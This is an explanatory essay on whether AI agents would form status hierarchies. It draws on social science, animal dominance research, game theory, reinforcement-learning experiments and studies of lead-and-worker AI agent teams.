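# Whether AI agents would form status hierarchies, and how far these would resemble human ones

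## What a status hierarchy is and what would count as one among AI agents

A status hierarchy is a ranking of a group's members by the respect and deference they receive from the others. Members broadly agree on the ranking, and it lasts beyond a single encounter. Social scientists find such rankings in workplaces, friendship groups and neighbourhoods, and biologists study closely related ones in animals. The animal research began with Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who at age ten started keeping notebooks on which of his chickens pecked which. *The centennial of the pecking order* recounts that he found some hens could peck all the others while some were pecked by everyone, and that he published the result in 1922 as a "Hackliste", or pecking order.

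AI agents are AI systems that take actions over many steps toward a goal. People run these agents in groups, and in some groups a few agents end up directing the work, others follow, and others get no reply at all. Whether agents that work together would form status hierarchies, and how far these would resemble human ones, depends partly on what "hierarchy" means. The word covers several kinds of rank, and an agent that ranks high in one often doesn't in another. A ranking that looks human may also have a cause unrelated to human society. An agent that gives orders because its operator told it to is in a different position from one whose judgement the others have come to rely on.

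### Kinds of rank

Status is different from authority, and a person can have one without the other. Suppose an engineer at a firm has no senior title, but colleagues show her their designs before anyone else and usually change a plan if she doubts it. She has status. Her manager, who got his job through an uncle, has authority because he assigns the projects and approves holidays, and people do as he tells them, but nobody asks his opinion of a design. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, use nearly the same case, a supervisor who owes his job to nepotism, to show that a person can have power over others without their respect.

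Status can be defined as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person because they think that person can help them reach their own goals. It therefore depends more on what other people think of a person than on the person's actual qualities. *Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008) points out that a confident but incompetent person can gain status, and that an achievement nobody notices adds nothing to it.

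Deference, defined narrowly, means changing one's judgement or action toward another's because of who the other is. A colleague defers to the engineer if he redraws a beam because she frowned at it, when he would have ignored the same frown from someone else. If he redraws it because she found a mistake in his arithmetic, she has persuaded him instead.

Dominance is rank that a member holds because others yield to force or threat. Prestige is rank that others freely give to someone whose skill or knowledge they value. Henrich and Gil-White made this distinction in *The evolution of prestige* (2001) and traced prestige to learning. In their account, people who want to copy a skilled person defer to that person in exchange for staying close. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) gave groups of strangers a joint task in a laboratory and then had the members judge one another.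 Members who intimidated others and members who shared expertise both gained influence, but the group liked only those who shared expertise.

Scholars disagree about how status, prestige and dominance relate. Anderson and his co-authors treat prestige as another name for status and exclude dominance, whereas evolutionary psychologists, according to a comparison by Cheng and colleagues, count dominance and prestige as two types of status. The narrower usage is more helpful for AI agents because they can yield to a threat of losing points without anything resembling esteem, and using "status" for both would hide the difference.

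Authority is the ability to assign work or forbid actions and be obeyed, whether or not anyone admires the person who has it. The idea comes from Weber (1922), who defined the underlying relation in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* as the probability that a given group will obey a given command. He distinguished this from influence. A big bank that can force smaller banks into a cartel has influence over them but not authority, like a skilled debater with an audience. The bank would have authority only if its managers could issue orders that the smaller banks would probably obey because they were orders, whatever their content. For Weber, the obeying party's own opinion of the command does not matter. This makes authority the easiest kind of rank to attribute to a machine, since an observer needs to see only orders and compliance.

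Formal rank is a position on an organisation chart, where a designer sets the ranks and reporting lines before a group starts work. It usually brings authority and often status, though not always, as the manager with the uncle shows. A formal rank also remains when the person holding it leaves. Informal ranks are not set in advance, but Magee and Galinsky report that people in small groups form them quickly, within minutes in some experiments, starting from cues as slight as who speaks more.

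### What the agents are and how they meet

Most of the agents relevant here run on a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of mostly human writing to continue text. The model alone only produces text, so to turn it into an agent, a developer adds software that carries out the actions the model writes down, such as sending a message or running a program, and feeds the results back to it as new text. This loop repeats until the agent finishes the task or uses up its budget, the amount of computation or text it is allowed. Before the first step, the operator supplies a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that may describe the agent's job, its colleagues and its place among them.

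Agents also interact through text, with one agent's message becoming part of another's input directly or through a shared file or message board. Two agents may be runs of the same model. In the experiments in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), each run began without shared memory or earlier context, and its only information about its partner came from the prompts.

Other settings are far more elaborate. Fortune (2026) described simulated towns of ten agents each, with more than 40 locations, including a police station and a town hall. Each agent had over 120 tools for tasks such as communicating, voting and managing resources. The researchers also wrote laws banning theft, property destruction and deception, and built in democratic procedures, economic pressure and scarcity.

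Humans judge one another's standing from faces, voices and posture, whereas an agent that works through text has only what its model learned in training and what arrives in its input. People decided much of what that input contains. Before concluding that the agents in such a town invented a leader, one would want to know what purpose the town hall was given, since that may already have suggested one.

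### What hierarchy does for a group

Social scientists assign hierarchy two main functions, and Magee and Galinsky give the standard account of both. The first is coordination. People working toward one goal have to settle who does what and whose plan prevails, and a ranking lets them do this without negotiating each time. Magee and Galinsky cite evidence that work becomes confused and inefficient when roles are unclear, and that even a team of top performers does worse if nothing differentiates its members.

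The second function is to motivate people. Higher rank brings money, comfort and control, so they work to get it, and the group gains as long as it promotes people for things that help the group.

People also seem to want status for its own sake, and to want more of it than others have. In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) gave 226 participants made-up reports of how much status their group had granted them and the other members. Participants with high status reported greater well-being when the others had low status than when everyone had high status, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .051). Participants reported no greater well-being when everyone had high status than when everyone had low status.

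The coordinating function of a status hierarchy applies to AI agents more readily than the motivating function. Any group that divides a task has to coordinate, so agents could benefit from a ranking even if they did not care about rank. But an agent will work harder for a promotion only if its training or its operator has tied some reward to promotion, or if it has learned from human text to act as if promotion mattered.

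The benefits of hierarchies are also not enough reason to expect agents to adopt them. Magee and Galinsky acknowledge that hierarchies can do harm, for instance by making corruption routine. Anderson and Hildreth go further, citing an earlier review to argue that status inequality on balance hampers a group's performance. Even when a ranking benefits the group, that benefit is a better explanation of why the ranking persists than of how it began.

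### Three explanations

Suppose a group of agents does end up ranked. There are three main candidates for the cause.

According to the incentive explanation, the hierarchy arose because ranking benefited the agents, whatever they knew of human society. Two agents that want the same thing both lose if they fight over it every time, and a settled habit of one giving way can leave both better off. The cleanest evidence comes from agents that have never processed language. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) reports that simple programs trained by reward alone in a game of repeated conflict formed stable pecking orders without being assigned ranks. These hierarchies were based on dominance, though, and the game included nothing that would have allowed prestige to develop.

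According to the imitation explanation, the models learned ranked behaviour from human text. Novels, office emails and military memoirs are full of people deferring to their superiors, and a model that continues text in the style of its sources could reproduce the pattern even where it serves no purpose. The sources also include social science. Barkett thinks the models he tested had almost certainly learned from writing about the experiment he was adapting, and he concedes that he cannot tell from his design whether they had learned a social pattern or were reproducing the experiment's finding.

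According to the design explanation, the hierarchy comes from roles, rules or displays that people built into the setting. For example, a system prompt might call one agent the team leader. A message board that sorts posts by votes can also push a few agents to the top, even if nobody intended to rank them.

These causes will probably combine in practice. For example, an operator might name one agent the lead. The other agents' models have learned from human writing how juniors address a lead, and following the lead's plan uses less of their budget than drawing up rival plans. It is then more useful to ask how much of the ranking would remain if one of the causes went away than to look for a single true explanation.

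### The minimum for a status hierarchy

Three conditions have to hold before the term applies: unequal deference, agreement about who ranks where, and persistence.

Unequal deference means that some members give way to others more than the others give way to them. Frequent deference does not count if it is mutual. Barkett had pairs of agents running on the same model rate film reviews, see each other's ratings and then revise their own. When the prompts described the two as equals, each moved toward its partner in a little over 40% of trials, and their rates differed by only 1.6 percentage points, so there was almost no ranking despite frequent accommodation. When the prompts made one agent a senior expert and the other a junior trainee, the junior's rate of moving toward its partner was 35 percentage points higher than the senior's. Because the task and the model were the same in both conditions,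 this gap can be attributed to rank.

Pairwise deference forms a group ranking only when members largely agree on whom to defer to. If each of ten agents defers to a different favourite, the group has no ranking. Human groups tend to agree, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to shared goals, since a person who can advance those goals looks valuable to every member. Agents can agree in this sense without holding opinions about rank, as long as an observer who knows whom most of them defer to can predict whom the rest will defer to. The agreement can also be partial, and animal researchers have measures of how close a ranking comes to a single unbroken line.

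Persistence means that the order holds from one encounter to the next. Biologists require this of pairs. *DomArchive*, a collection of a century of published dominance data, uses a definition in which a dominance relationship is a predictable pattern where the same member of the pair typically yields. Persistence is harder for AI agents, because an agent that starts a run without memory has no record of who outranked it before. The order therefore has to be stored in something that lasts, such as a shared log or a reputation score, or in the models themselves through further training. If the order returns only because the system prompt restates it, only an assigned organisation chart has persisted.

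By this standard, Barkett's result shows a component of a status hierarchy but not a complete one, although the title of his thesis suggests otherwise. Each pair met for only one trial, and two agents cannot show agreement across a group. A pecking order can meet all three conditions if yielding to a threat counts as deference, but it is still a ranking by dominance. To call a ranking one of status, an observer also needs some sign that the agents would keep deferring even if they could refuse without penalty and had no instruction to defer.

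Several things that look like hierarchy fail these conditions. The most common is unequal activity. An agent with a bigger budget will post more messages, so a chart of messages per agent will show a steep slope whether or not any agent defers to another. Attention is more closely related to status but still separate from it. Magee and Galinsky give the example of the only member of a minority in an organisation, who may attract a great deal of attention while having low status. They treat attention as more basic than status and say it may help produce status, while influence follows from status.

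A division of labour isn't a status hierarchy either. Anderson and Hildreth imagine a scientific team that defers to its best theorist when forming hypotheses, to its best statistician when analysing the data, and to its best writer when reporting the results. Members defer to one another at every stage but have equal status overall, which Anderson and Hildreth say is extraordinarily rare among people. Work can also be organised without command. In an ant colony, according to *Exploration adjustment by ant colonies*, no central individual instructs the others, and workers take up tasks in response to local cues. Gordon (2015), in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, doubts that even "division of labour" fits, because there is little evidence that individual insects keep to one task for long. A group of AI agents in which one writes code, another tests it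 and a third drafts the documentation may likewise have no status ranking.

Rank is also distinct from ability. An agent's rank consists in how the other agents treat it, which test scores don't measure. A stronger model may well come out on top, but ordering agents by the strength of their models doesn't show that they have a hierarchy. Chase and Lindquist (2016), in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, examined a similar view of animal groups, which treats a hierarchy as a spread of individuals with more or less of some valued quality. They found that this view accounted poorly for how small groups of hens and cichlid fish formed their hierarchies.

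## Rank from contests over scarce resources

A group can become ranked even when its members are equally able and care only about their own gains, because they may lose more by fighting over every prize than the prizes are worth. Biologists first used this reasoning to explain animal fights. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, trace it to a 1973 article by John Maynard Smith and George Price, who wanted to know why animals of the same species seldom injure each other seriously. Maynard Smith and Price looked at what each animal stood to gain or lose by fighting, whereas a common explanation at the time was that animals hold back for the good of the species.

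### The hawk-dove game

In the hawk-dove game, two contestants each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to fight for a prize (play hawk) or yield (play dove). Suppose the prize is worth 2 points and the loser of a fight loses 6 points. If both fight, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 6, for an average of −2. If only one fights, it takes the prize and the other gets nothing. If both yield, they share the prize.

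| A contestant's average payoff | Opponent fights | Opponent yields |
|---|---|---|
| It fights | −2 | 2 |
| It yields | 0 | 1 |

Without ranks, a population where everyone yields or everyone fights is unstable. A contestant gets 2 instead of 1 by fighting when everyone else yields, and 0 instead of −2 by yielding when everyone else fights. If opponents fight with probability *p*, a contestant gets 2 − 4*p* on average by fighting and 1 − *p* by yielding. The population is in balance when these are equal, at *p* = 1/3, and each contestant then gets about 0.67 on average. Each would get 1 if everyone yielded and shared the resource. The difference comes from the one encounter in nine where both fight.

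If both contestants know that one outranks the other, and the lower-ranked one always yields, nobody fights. The higher-ranked one gets 2 and the other gets 0, so the pair averages 1. The arrangement needs no outside enforcement, because neither contestant can gain by changing its behaviour alone. If the lower-ranked one fights back, it gets −2 instead of 0, and if the higher-ranked one turns peaceful, it gets 1 instead of 2. The lower-ranked contestant was better off without ranks, when it got 0.67, but yielding is still its best choice as long as it expects its opponent to fight more than a third of the time.

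The same threshold could give rise to ranks between equals. If one contestant fights slightly more than a third of the time, the other does best to yield, which makes fighting even more advantageous for the first. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) describes this outcome in Chicken, a game with the same structure. Of two simple learning programs, one learned always to fight and the other always to yield, and small differences in their starting parameters decided which program took which role. Luck matters less if one program accounts for how the other learns, because it can steer its opponent into yielding, for instance by committing itself to fight whatever happens.

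All this depends on fights doing serious harm. If losing a fight reduced a contestant's payoff by only 1, one that fought back would average 0.5 and have no reason to accept the bottom place. Leimar and McNamara give the extreme case of newly emerged honeybee queens. At most one can inherit the colony, so a queen gains nothing by withdrawing, and the queens fight to the death.

It is less clear whether animals ever settle contests by convention alone. Leimar and McNamara describe an experiment with speckled wood butterflies, whose males hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor. The experimenter netted the owner of a patch, waited until another male had moved in, and released the first. The new owner won every time, as if ownership decided the contest. But in later field observations, returning owners usually won their patches back after a contest in the air. Leimar and McNamara think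 owners mostly win because they are stronger or value the patch more. Artificial contestants allow a cleaner test, since a researcher can make them equally strong.

### How early luck hardens into rank

In a group, one lucky win can affect more than one relationship. Winning a contest can make an individual more likely to win the next one, even against an opponent it has never met. This is called a winner effect, and a corresponding loser effect can follow a defeat.

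Hickey and Davidsen (2017), in *Self-organization and time-stability of social hierarchies*, built a mathematical model in which a ranking can come only from such effects. Everyone starts with the same status, and the model repeatedly picks two members at random to fight. If the higher-status member has status *S*₁ and its opponent has *S*₂, the higher-status one wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*S*₂/*S*₁)^α)

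The parameter α sets how much of an advantage status gives. At α = 0, both members are equally likely to win a fight. At α = 1, a member with twice its opponent's status wins two fights in three, and at very high values it almost always wins. After each fight, the loser gives a fixed fraction δ of its status to the winner. "Status" here is only a score of past fights, so it measures dominance rather than esteem.

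If two members start at 1, with α = 1 and δ = 0.2, each has a 50% chance of winning the first fight, which leaves the winner with 1.2 and the loser with 0.8. The winner then has a 60% chance in a rematch and, if it wins again, a 68% chance in the third fight. The favourite loses a lot in an upset because it gives up a fifth of a larger amount. If the underdog wins the third fight, the two are nearly level again, at about 1.09 and 0.91.

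The long-run distribution of status depends mostly on α. When each fight is a coin toss, the distribution settles into a steady shape, but members keep changing places within it because high status does not protect its holder. When status gives a large advantage, inequality grows until one member has almost all the status. Hickey and Davidsen saw this at α values of 0.6 and 0.8, with δ at 0.14. At 0.2 and 0.4, the distribution looked settled but was drifting very slowly toward the same end. Such a hierarchy would probably look stable to someone who watched it only briefly, which is a reason for caution about short experiments with AI agents.

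Contestants can also decline to fight. In *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation*, Kura, Broom and Kandler (2016) modelled physically identical animals that retreat when their own strength falls below some fraction of their opponent's. Suppose a win adds 10% to strength, a loss removes 10%, and an animal retreats if it has less than 85% of its opponent's strength. Chance decides a first fight between equals, but the loser then has about 82% of the winner's strength, so it gives way if they meet again straight away. When the animals in the model used the best threshold, the hierarchy formed quickly and fights then stopped.

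Such effects don't always rank a whole group. In Lee Dugatkin's simulations of groups of four, as summarised by Kura and colleagues, winner effects alone produced a complete ranking, but loser effects alone produced a clear top member and left the order of the others unclear.

Animal experiments support these models only in part. Chase and Lindquist report that in one species of cichlid fish, those that had lost a contest lost their next one 87% of the time in isolated pairs but only 59% of the time in groups of four, which was not distinguishable from chance. Fixed differences between the fish didn't determine the order either. When researchers separated groups of four for two weeks, long enough for the fish to forget one another, and then reassembled them, 73% of the groups formed a different hierarchy.

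Ranks seem to be more consistent in mice. Reinwald, Ghanayem and colleagues (2026), in *Individual differences drive social hierarchies in male mouse societies*, moved 79 male mice through groups of nine or ten with changing membership, and their ranks stayed stable across groups. How much luck affects rank therefore probably depends on the species and on how much the individuals differ to begin with. Agents running on the same model start out much more alike than mice do, so I expect luck to matter more among them than among agents running on different models.

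### The Chicken Coop experiment

Rachum and colleagues used reinforcement learning to test whether artificial agents would rank themselves. In this kind of training, an agent tries actions, and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Biologists have modelled animals in a similar way. In *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022), individuals learn when to be aggressive from rewards and penalties that depend on relative fighting ability. In Rachum and colleagues' Chicken Coop study, by contrast, all agents were equally strong.

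Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate populations of six agents, and each agent had its own neural network. Agents never met agents from another population. In every episode, the Chicken Coop environment divided the six at random into three pairs, and each pair played one round of Chicken. An agent saw only a number identifying its opponent, with no record of earlier rounds. If one agent played hawk and the other dove, the hawk got 5 and the dove got −2. Two doves got 0 each, and two hawks got −10 each. Agents got no reward for rank itself. After every 512 episodes, the algorithm adjusted the networks.

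To measure dominance, they calculated how often each member of a pair played hawk against the other. If the two rates differed by more than 55 percentage points, the more aggressive agent counted as dominant. An agent that played hawk 90% of the time would dominate one that did so 20% of the time, but a gap of 40 points, such as 70% against 30%, would be too small. They then combined the fifteen pairwise relationships into a hierarchy. Some hierarchies form an unbroken line from top to bottom, and others contain a cycle, where A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A.

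The 300 populations produced 248 different stable hierarchies, and the most common ones appeared only three times each. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle.

Cycles were surprisingly rare. The directions of fifteen relationships can combine in 32,768 ways, and by Chase and Lindquist's formula, only 720 of these form an unbroken line. If each pair had settled its relationship independently, about 2% of the populations would have formed such a line. Something in the training must have linked the relationships.

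Which agent came out on top, however, looks like pure luck. If each of the 17 hierarchies with cycles appeared only once, the other 283 populations produced 231 different linear rankings. Drawing 283 times at random from the 720 possible linear rankings would give an average of about 234 different ones.

The unbroken lines may come from how the agents learned. Each agent used one network for all five opponents, so learning to fight one could have made it readier to fight the others, which would be a winner effect that nobody programmed.

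A second experiment gives this idea some support. Rachum and colleagues took agents from a population that had settled its hierarchy and put them in a new population, where untrained agents took the remaining numbers. Looking only at pairs of newcomers, they checked whether the one who came to dominate had the same number as the dominant agent in the corresponding pair from the old population. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median match with the old hierarchy was 80%, compared with about 50% expected for unrelated hierarchies.

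The experienced agents took no part in the pairs that were counted, so they could influence those pairs only through their own games with the newcomers, in which they fought some and yielded to others according to number. A newcomer that met little resistance from them presumably became more aggressive toward everyone. The experienced agents also punished newcomers who fought agents above their old rank, since two hawks each got −10. Rachum and colleagues suggest that the newcomers could then teach a third population, and that this could continue indefinitely. At 80% per step, though, the original order would probably fade after a few generations unless something corrected the errors.

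They also compared their agents with groups of 12 male mice. In both, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. This comparison is the weaker part of the study, because the researchers chose the learning rate that made the agents and mice look most alike, which partly explains the resemblance.

### What happens without recognition

The hierarchies depended on agents' ability to tell one another apart. Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's number with a random one in 0% to 100% of rounds, in steps of 10%, and trained ten populations at each step. As agents became less able to identify their opponents accurately, differences in aggression within pairs shrank and the tendency to form a hierarchy weakened.

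A ranking with more than two levels needs agents that behave differently toward different opponents. Agents that can't tell their opponents apart have to treat them all alike, though a population of them could still divide into fighters and yielders. Suppose two agents always fight and four always yield. A fighter averages 2 per round and would average −0.4 if it switched to yielding. A yielder averages −0.8 and would average −1 if it switched to fighting, so no agent gains by switching. But the two fighters each lose 10 whenever they meet, because neither can learn to yield to the other while still fighting the rest.

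Real hens face a similar difficulty as their groups grow. According to *The looks matter*, a study of aggression in domestic fowl, hens in small groups probably recognise one another and remember who won, whereas hens in large groups fight less than expected and seem more tolerant of each other. A visible sign can partly replace memory. *Phenotype alteration causes long-term changes to the social strategies of victimised birds* was based on the expectation that hens in large groups respond to badges of status, which are physical features that indicate rank. For AI agents, a name or a displayed score could serve the same purpose, and reputation also depends on this kind of recognition.

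Recognition can also make a group less cooperative. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), learning agents cooperated less when they could see who they were playing against. Uncooperative agents learned to pick out the ones that always cooperated and to avoid the ones that retaliated. Showing agents more of their opponents' past actions reduced the problem.

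### How much the designers decided

The Chicken Coop agents had learned nothing from human text, so the study shows that incentives can produce dominance relationships without imitation. It is harder to rule out that the experiment's design produced them. Rachum and colleagues were looking for the simplest environment that could produce dominance relationships, and they chose a game whose stable outcomes include either agent yielding while the other does not.

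The rewards in Chicken Coop also favoured inequality more than the hawk-dove game requires. In a hawk-dove game with a prize of 2 and a fight penalty of 6, two contestants who share get the same total as a ranked pair, although sharing isn't stable. In Chicken Coop, a hawk and a dove got 3 between them, the highest total for any pair in a single round, while two doves got 0.

Taking turns would have been just as productive and would have given each agent 1.5 on average. The agents could not arrange this, because they could not work out whose turn it was from the opponent's number. The study therefore cannot show whether agents with a memory would have preferred taking turns to forming ranks.

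Simple learning agents don't necessarily learn to take turns, even when they could. In *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), two to ten agents competed repeatedly for a single prize. An agent that reached it alone got the full reward. If several but not all arrived together, each got a small share, and if all arrived together, nobody got anything. Standard measures of how fairly the rewards were divided often exceeded 0.9 out of 1, but the agents took turns less well than agents acting at random. On one measure of turn-taking, groups of ten scored 92% below the random level without memory of earlier episodes and 10% below it with memory.

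Papadopoulos and colleagues cite an experiment with a related two-player game in which some human pairs did better, alternating almost perfectly. The agents' failure to take turns may therefore be due more to these particular learning programs than to scarcity. It is also unclear whether a ranking replaced turn-taking, because the fairness measures cannot distinguish regular sharing from long runs in which one agent takes the prize.

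One-sided yielding has also appeared in a task that looks less like a fight. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), Reddi and Vinnicombe trained two agents to cross a grid without colliding. Although their starting positions were symmetrical, one learned to go straight and the other learned to wait or step aside. The one that went straight was whichever had found the reward first. This makes it less likely that the Chicken Coop result depends on one game or one training algorithm, though an experiment with two agents can't show whether a whole group would form a ranking. Rachum himself moved on to trying to get learning agents to form teams that cooperate internally and defect against outsiders, which he describes in *Research update* (2025).

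Some models build much of the ranking into their rules. In *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, Mao and Tino (2026) simulate agents that forage in groups of three, with one acting as speaker. Small differences between agents grew into lasting hierarchies when offspring varied enough from their parents. But the rules made more capable agents more likely to become the speaker, gave the speaker a larger share of the food, and let ability affect how many offspring an agent had. The model shows how an advantage can accumulate under such rules, but it gives little reason to expect agents to invent them.

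All of these contests also leave out a shared task, which most working agents have. A Chicken Coop agent could only fight or yield, and Rachum and colleagues list shared goals among the features a richer version should have. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) studies learning agents that do have a common goal. It calculates how strongly each agent's actions depend on the state of every other agent, and labels an agent a leader relative to another if the rest of the group depends on it more. Any difference counts, however small, so some "hierarchy" is almost guaranteed. Still, this kind of leadership could arise without threats or a contested prize, because one agent is in a better position for the others to follow.

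## Coordination costs and organisation charts designed by people

A group that shares a task may need a coordinator even if its members have nothing to fight over. Each member can read, remember and answer only so much, while the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the group. This argument doesn't depend on human psychology, so if it holds for people it should hold for AI agents too.

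### Counting the channels

A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could talk to each other. Five agents form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board in July 2026. A group of 1,200 has 719,400 pairs. A tree, where every agent except the one at the top reports to one superior, connects the same 1,200 agents with 1,199 links.

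The comparison makes hierarchy look more necessary than it is, because links don't have to form a chain of command. If 1,200 agents all write to one shared board, they need only 1,200 links, and no agent outranks another. But a board doesn't reduce reading. If each agent posts one report and everyone reads everything, the group does about 1.4 million readings. In a tree where each report goes only to the writer's superior, it does 1,199. The tree's main benefit is this reduction in reading, and a group could achieve some of it in other ways, for instance with a board that agents search instead of reading in full.

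The economist Roy Radner modelled a firm's managers as information processors of limited capacity in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993). He measured an organisation's efficiency by how many processors it needs and how long it takes to act on new information.

Suppose an organisation has to reduce 1,000 reports to one decision, and an agent can read one report or summary per minute. A single agent needs 1,000 minutes. If ten agents read 100 reports each and an eleventh reads their summaries, the job takes 110 minutes. With a hundred agents at the bottom, ten in the middle and one at the top, each agent reads ten items and the job takes 30 minutes. The first ten extra agents save 890 minutes, and the next hundred save only 80. All the agents are equally able, and one sits at the top because a single agent has to combine the final summaries.

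Layers can also help an organisation use specialist knowledge. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) argues that when it is hard to find someone who can solve a given problem, ordinary workers should handle the common problems and pass the exceptional ones to specialists. Suppose 10 problems in 100 are hard, but nobody can tell which ones in advance. A worker costs 1 per attempt and an expert costs 10. Sending all 100 to the expert costs 1,000, whereas letting the worker try first and pass on the failures costs 200.

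Developers already arrange AI models this way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes a setup in which a cheaper model, Sonnet 5, does the work and consults the more capable Fable 5 about once per task. On a programming test, the pair reached about 92% of Fable 5's performance at 63% of the cost. Fable 5's role is closer to a consultant's than a boss's, because it gives advice on request and doesn't direct the work.

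It is debatable how much of human hierarchy such models explain. Radner himself wrote in 1992 that the explanation may in many cases be "more sociological and psychological than purely economic". *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm* (Cukrowski, 1995) quotes this remark to argue against it. If Radner was right, agents with only economic reasons for hierarchy might build less of it than firms do.

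### What a tree costs

A coordinator can become a bottleneck. If one lead supervises 1,199 agents and each sends a 200-word report, the lead has to read about 240,000 words. Adding middle managers, so that the lead and each manager have eleven subordinates, would cut this to 2,200 words. But the lead would then read less than 1% of what the group wrote and would miss anything the summaries left out. A message between workers in distant branches would also have to pass through six links.

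*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loss in teams of AI agents. An agent working alone keeps the whole history of the task in one memory, whereas a team has to compress that history into messages. Larger organisations also take longer to process information, and *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) points out that this delay leaves them making decisions based on older facts.

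A tree can also pass errors down, because if the lead misreads the task, every worker receives a brief based on the misreading. But a lead that checks the workers' results can stop their errors from spreading. Kim and colleagues estimated from logs how much extra work coordination failures caused. Their measure of error amplification was 17.2 for teams whose members never communicated and 4.4 for teams with a lead. The measure counts wasted computation, so the large gap between these figures is not strong evidence for hierarchy. When they compared how often teams and single agents failed, the ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

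### How a designed team works

In Anthropic's Research feature for Claude, a lead agent receives the user's question. According to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, the lead splits the question into parts and creates a subagent for each. For a question about safety recalls at five carmakers, it might create one subagent per company. The subagents search the web in parallel, filter what they find and send summaries to the lead, which merges them into an answer. The lead has to give each subagent clear goals and limits, or they repeat one another's work.

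Anthropic gives each subagent its own tools and prompts, partly to keep their investigations independent. In Anthropic's internal tests, the team outperformed a single agent by more than 90%, but such systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat.

Anthropic's engineers gave one agent the role of lead, with the power to create subagents that report to it. The lead decides how to divide the question and what each subagent's brief contains. It didn't have to compete for its position, and a subagent can't take that position by doing good work.

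Other designs allow more contact between equals. In the team mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, one session leads the team, assigning tasks and combining the results, but teammates also message one another directly, according to Anthropic's documentation. Some designers deliberately copy firms, which is why their teams resemble companies. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani recommends putting a "feature lead" between the top agent and the workers, reasoning that a vice-president of engineering doesn't assign tasks to individual engineers either.

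*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a far larger team of 1,000 agents running on the same model. In 28.7 hours, they wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, starting from a list of 60 statements to prove and some earlier results. The prompts made one agent the lead, responsible for splitting up the problem and assigning the parts, and made the other 999 helpers who should expect work from the lead. Anthropic gave the team no other organisation, though every agent could write to a shared database.

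According to the news report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), the lead set up five database tables within ten minutes, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It divided the statements among groups of 16 or 17 helpers, about 999 divided by 60. Less than half an hour in, it postponed 47 statements that helpers had judged too hard for the time available and moved nearly everyone to ten others. Later, helpers increasingly created subtasks and took them without waiting for orders. For the hardest part of the proof, about 750 helpers built a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep.

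That tree ranked tasks rather than agents. The prompts had created only two ranks, so a helper on a tenth-level subtask wasn't ten ranks below anyone. No human manager could supervise 999 people directly, and the lead probably managed it only because helpers could find work in the database. In an earlier attempt at the same theorem, according to Martin, agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively until they moved to a platform that recorded which statements still needed proof. Agents can evidently use a shared record for some of what a coordinator would otherwise do. Without a comparable run that had no lead, it is unclear how much the lead contributed.

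### Teams with and without a lead

Kim and colleagues made the broadest controlled comparison. They tested single agents and four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. All had the same tools, prompts and limit on total computation. In one kind of team, a lead directed workers who didn't talk to each other. In another, peers debated until they agreed. The table shows each team's performance relative to a single agent on four of the six tasks.

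| Task | Single agent's score | Team with a lead | Peers who debate | Agents with no contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis was the task that most favoured a lead agent, but agents that never communicated achieved most of the same gain, so working in parallel seems to have mattered more than rank. Peers that debated each other came within about two percentage points of the team with a lead on this task and outperformed it on the other three in the table. Their coordination overhead relative to a single agent was also slightly lower, at 263% compared with 285%.

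The Minecraft task shows how a lead can do harm. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team with a lead had one agent research the recipe, a second check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between agents used computation that the team needed for the task.

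Better instructions can replace some of what a lead agent adds. The AI company Cohere compared single agents with lead-and-worker teams on rebuilding 200 programs without seeing their code, as reported in @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？*. With minimal instructions, the single agent's programs passed 52.1% of the hidden tests on average and the team's passed 61.8%. When Cohere told both to plan, build and then check, the scores rose to 57.7% and 63.1%, which cut the team's advantage from 9.7 points to 5.4. The teams cost four to seven times as much as the single agent. Additional workers helped most when they explored the original program. With a cheaper model in the worker roles, scores kept rising up to 16 explorers but slipped with more than four builders or checkers.

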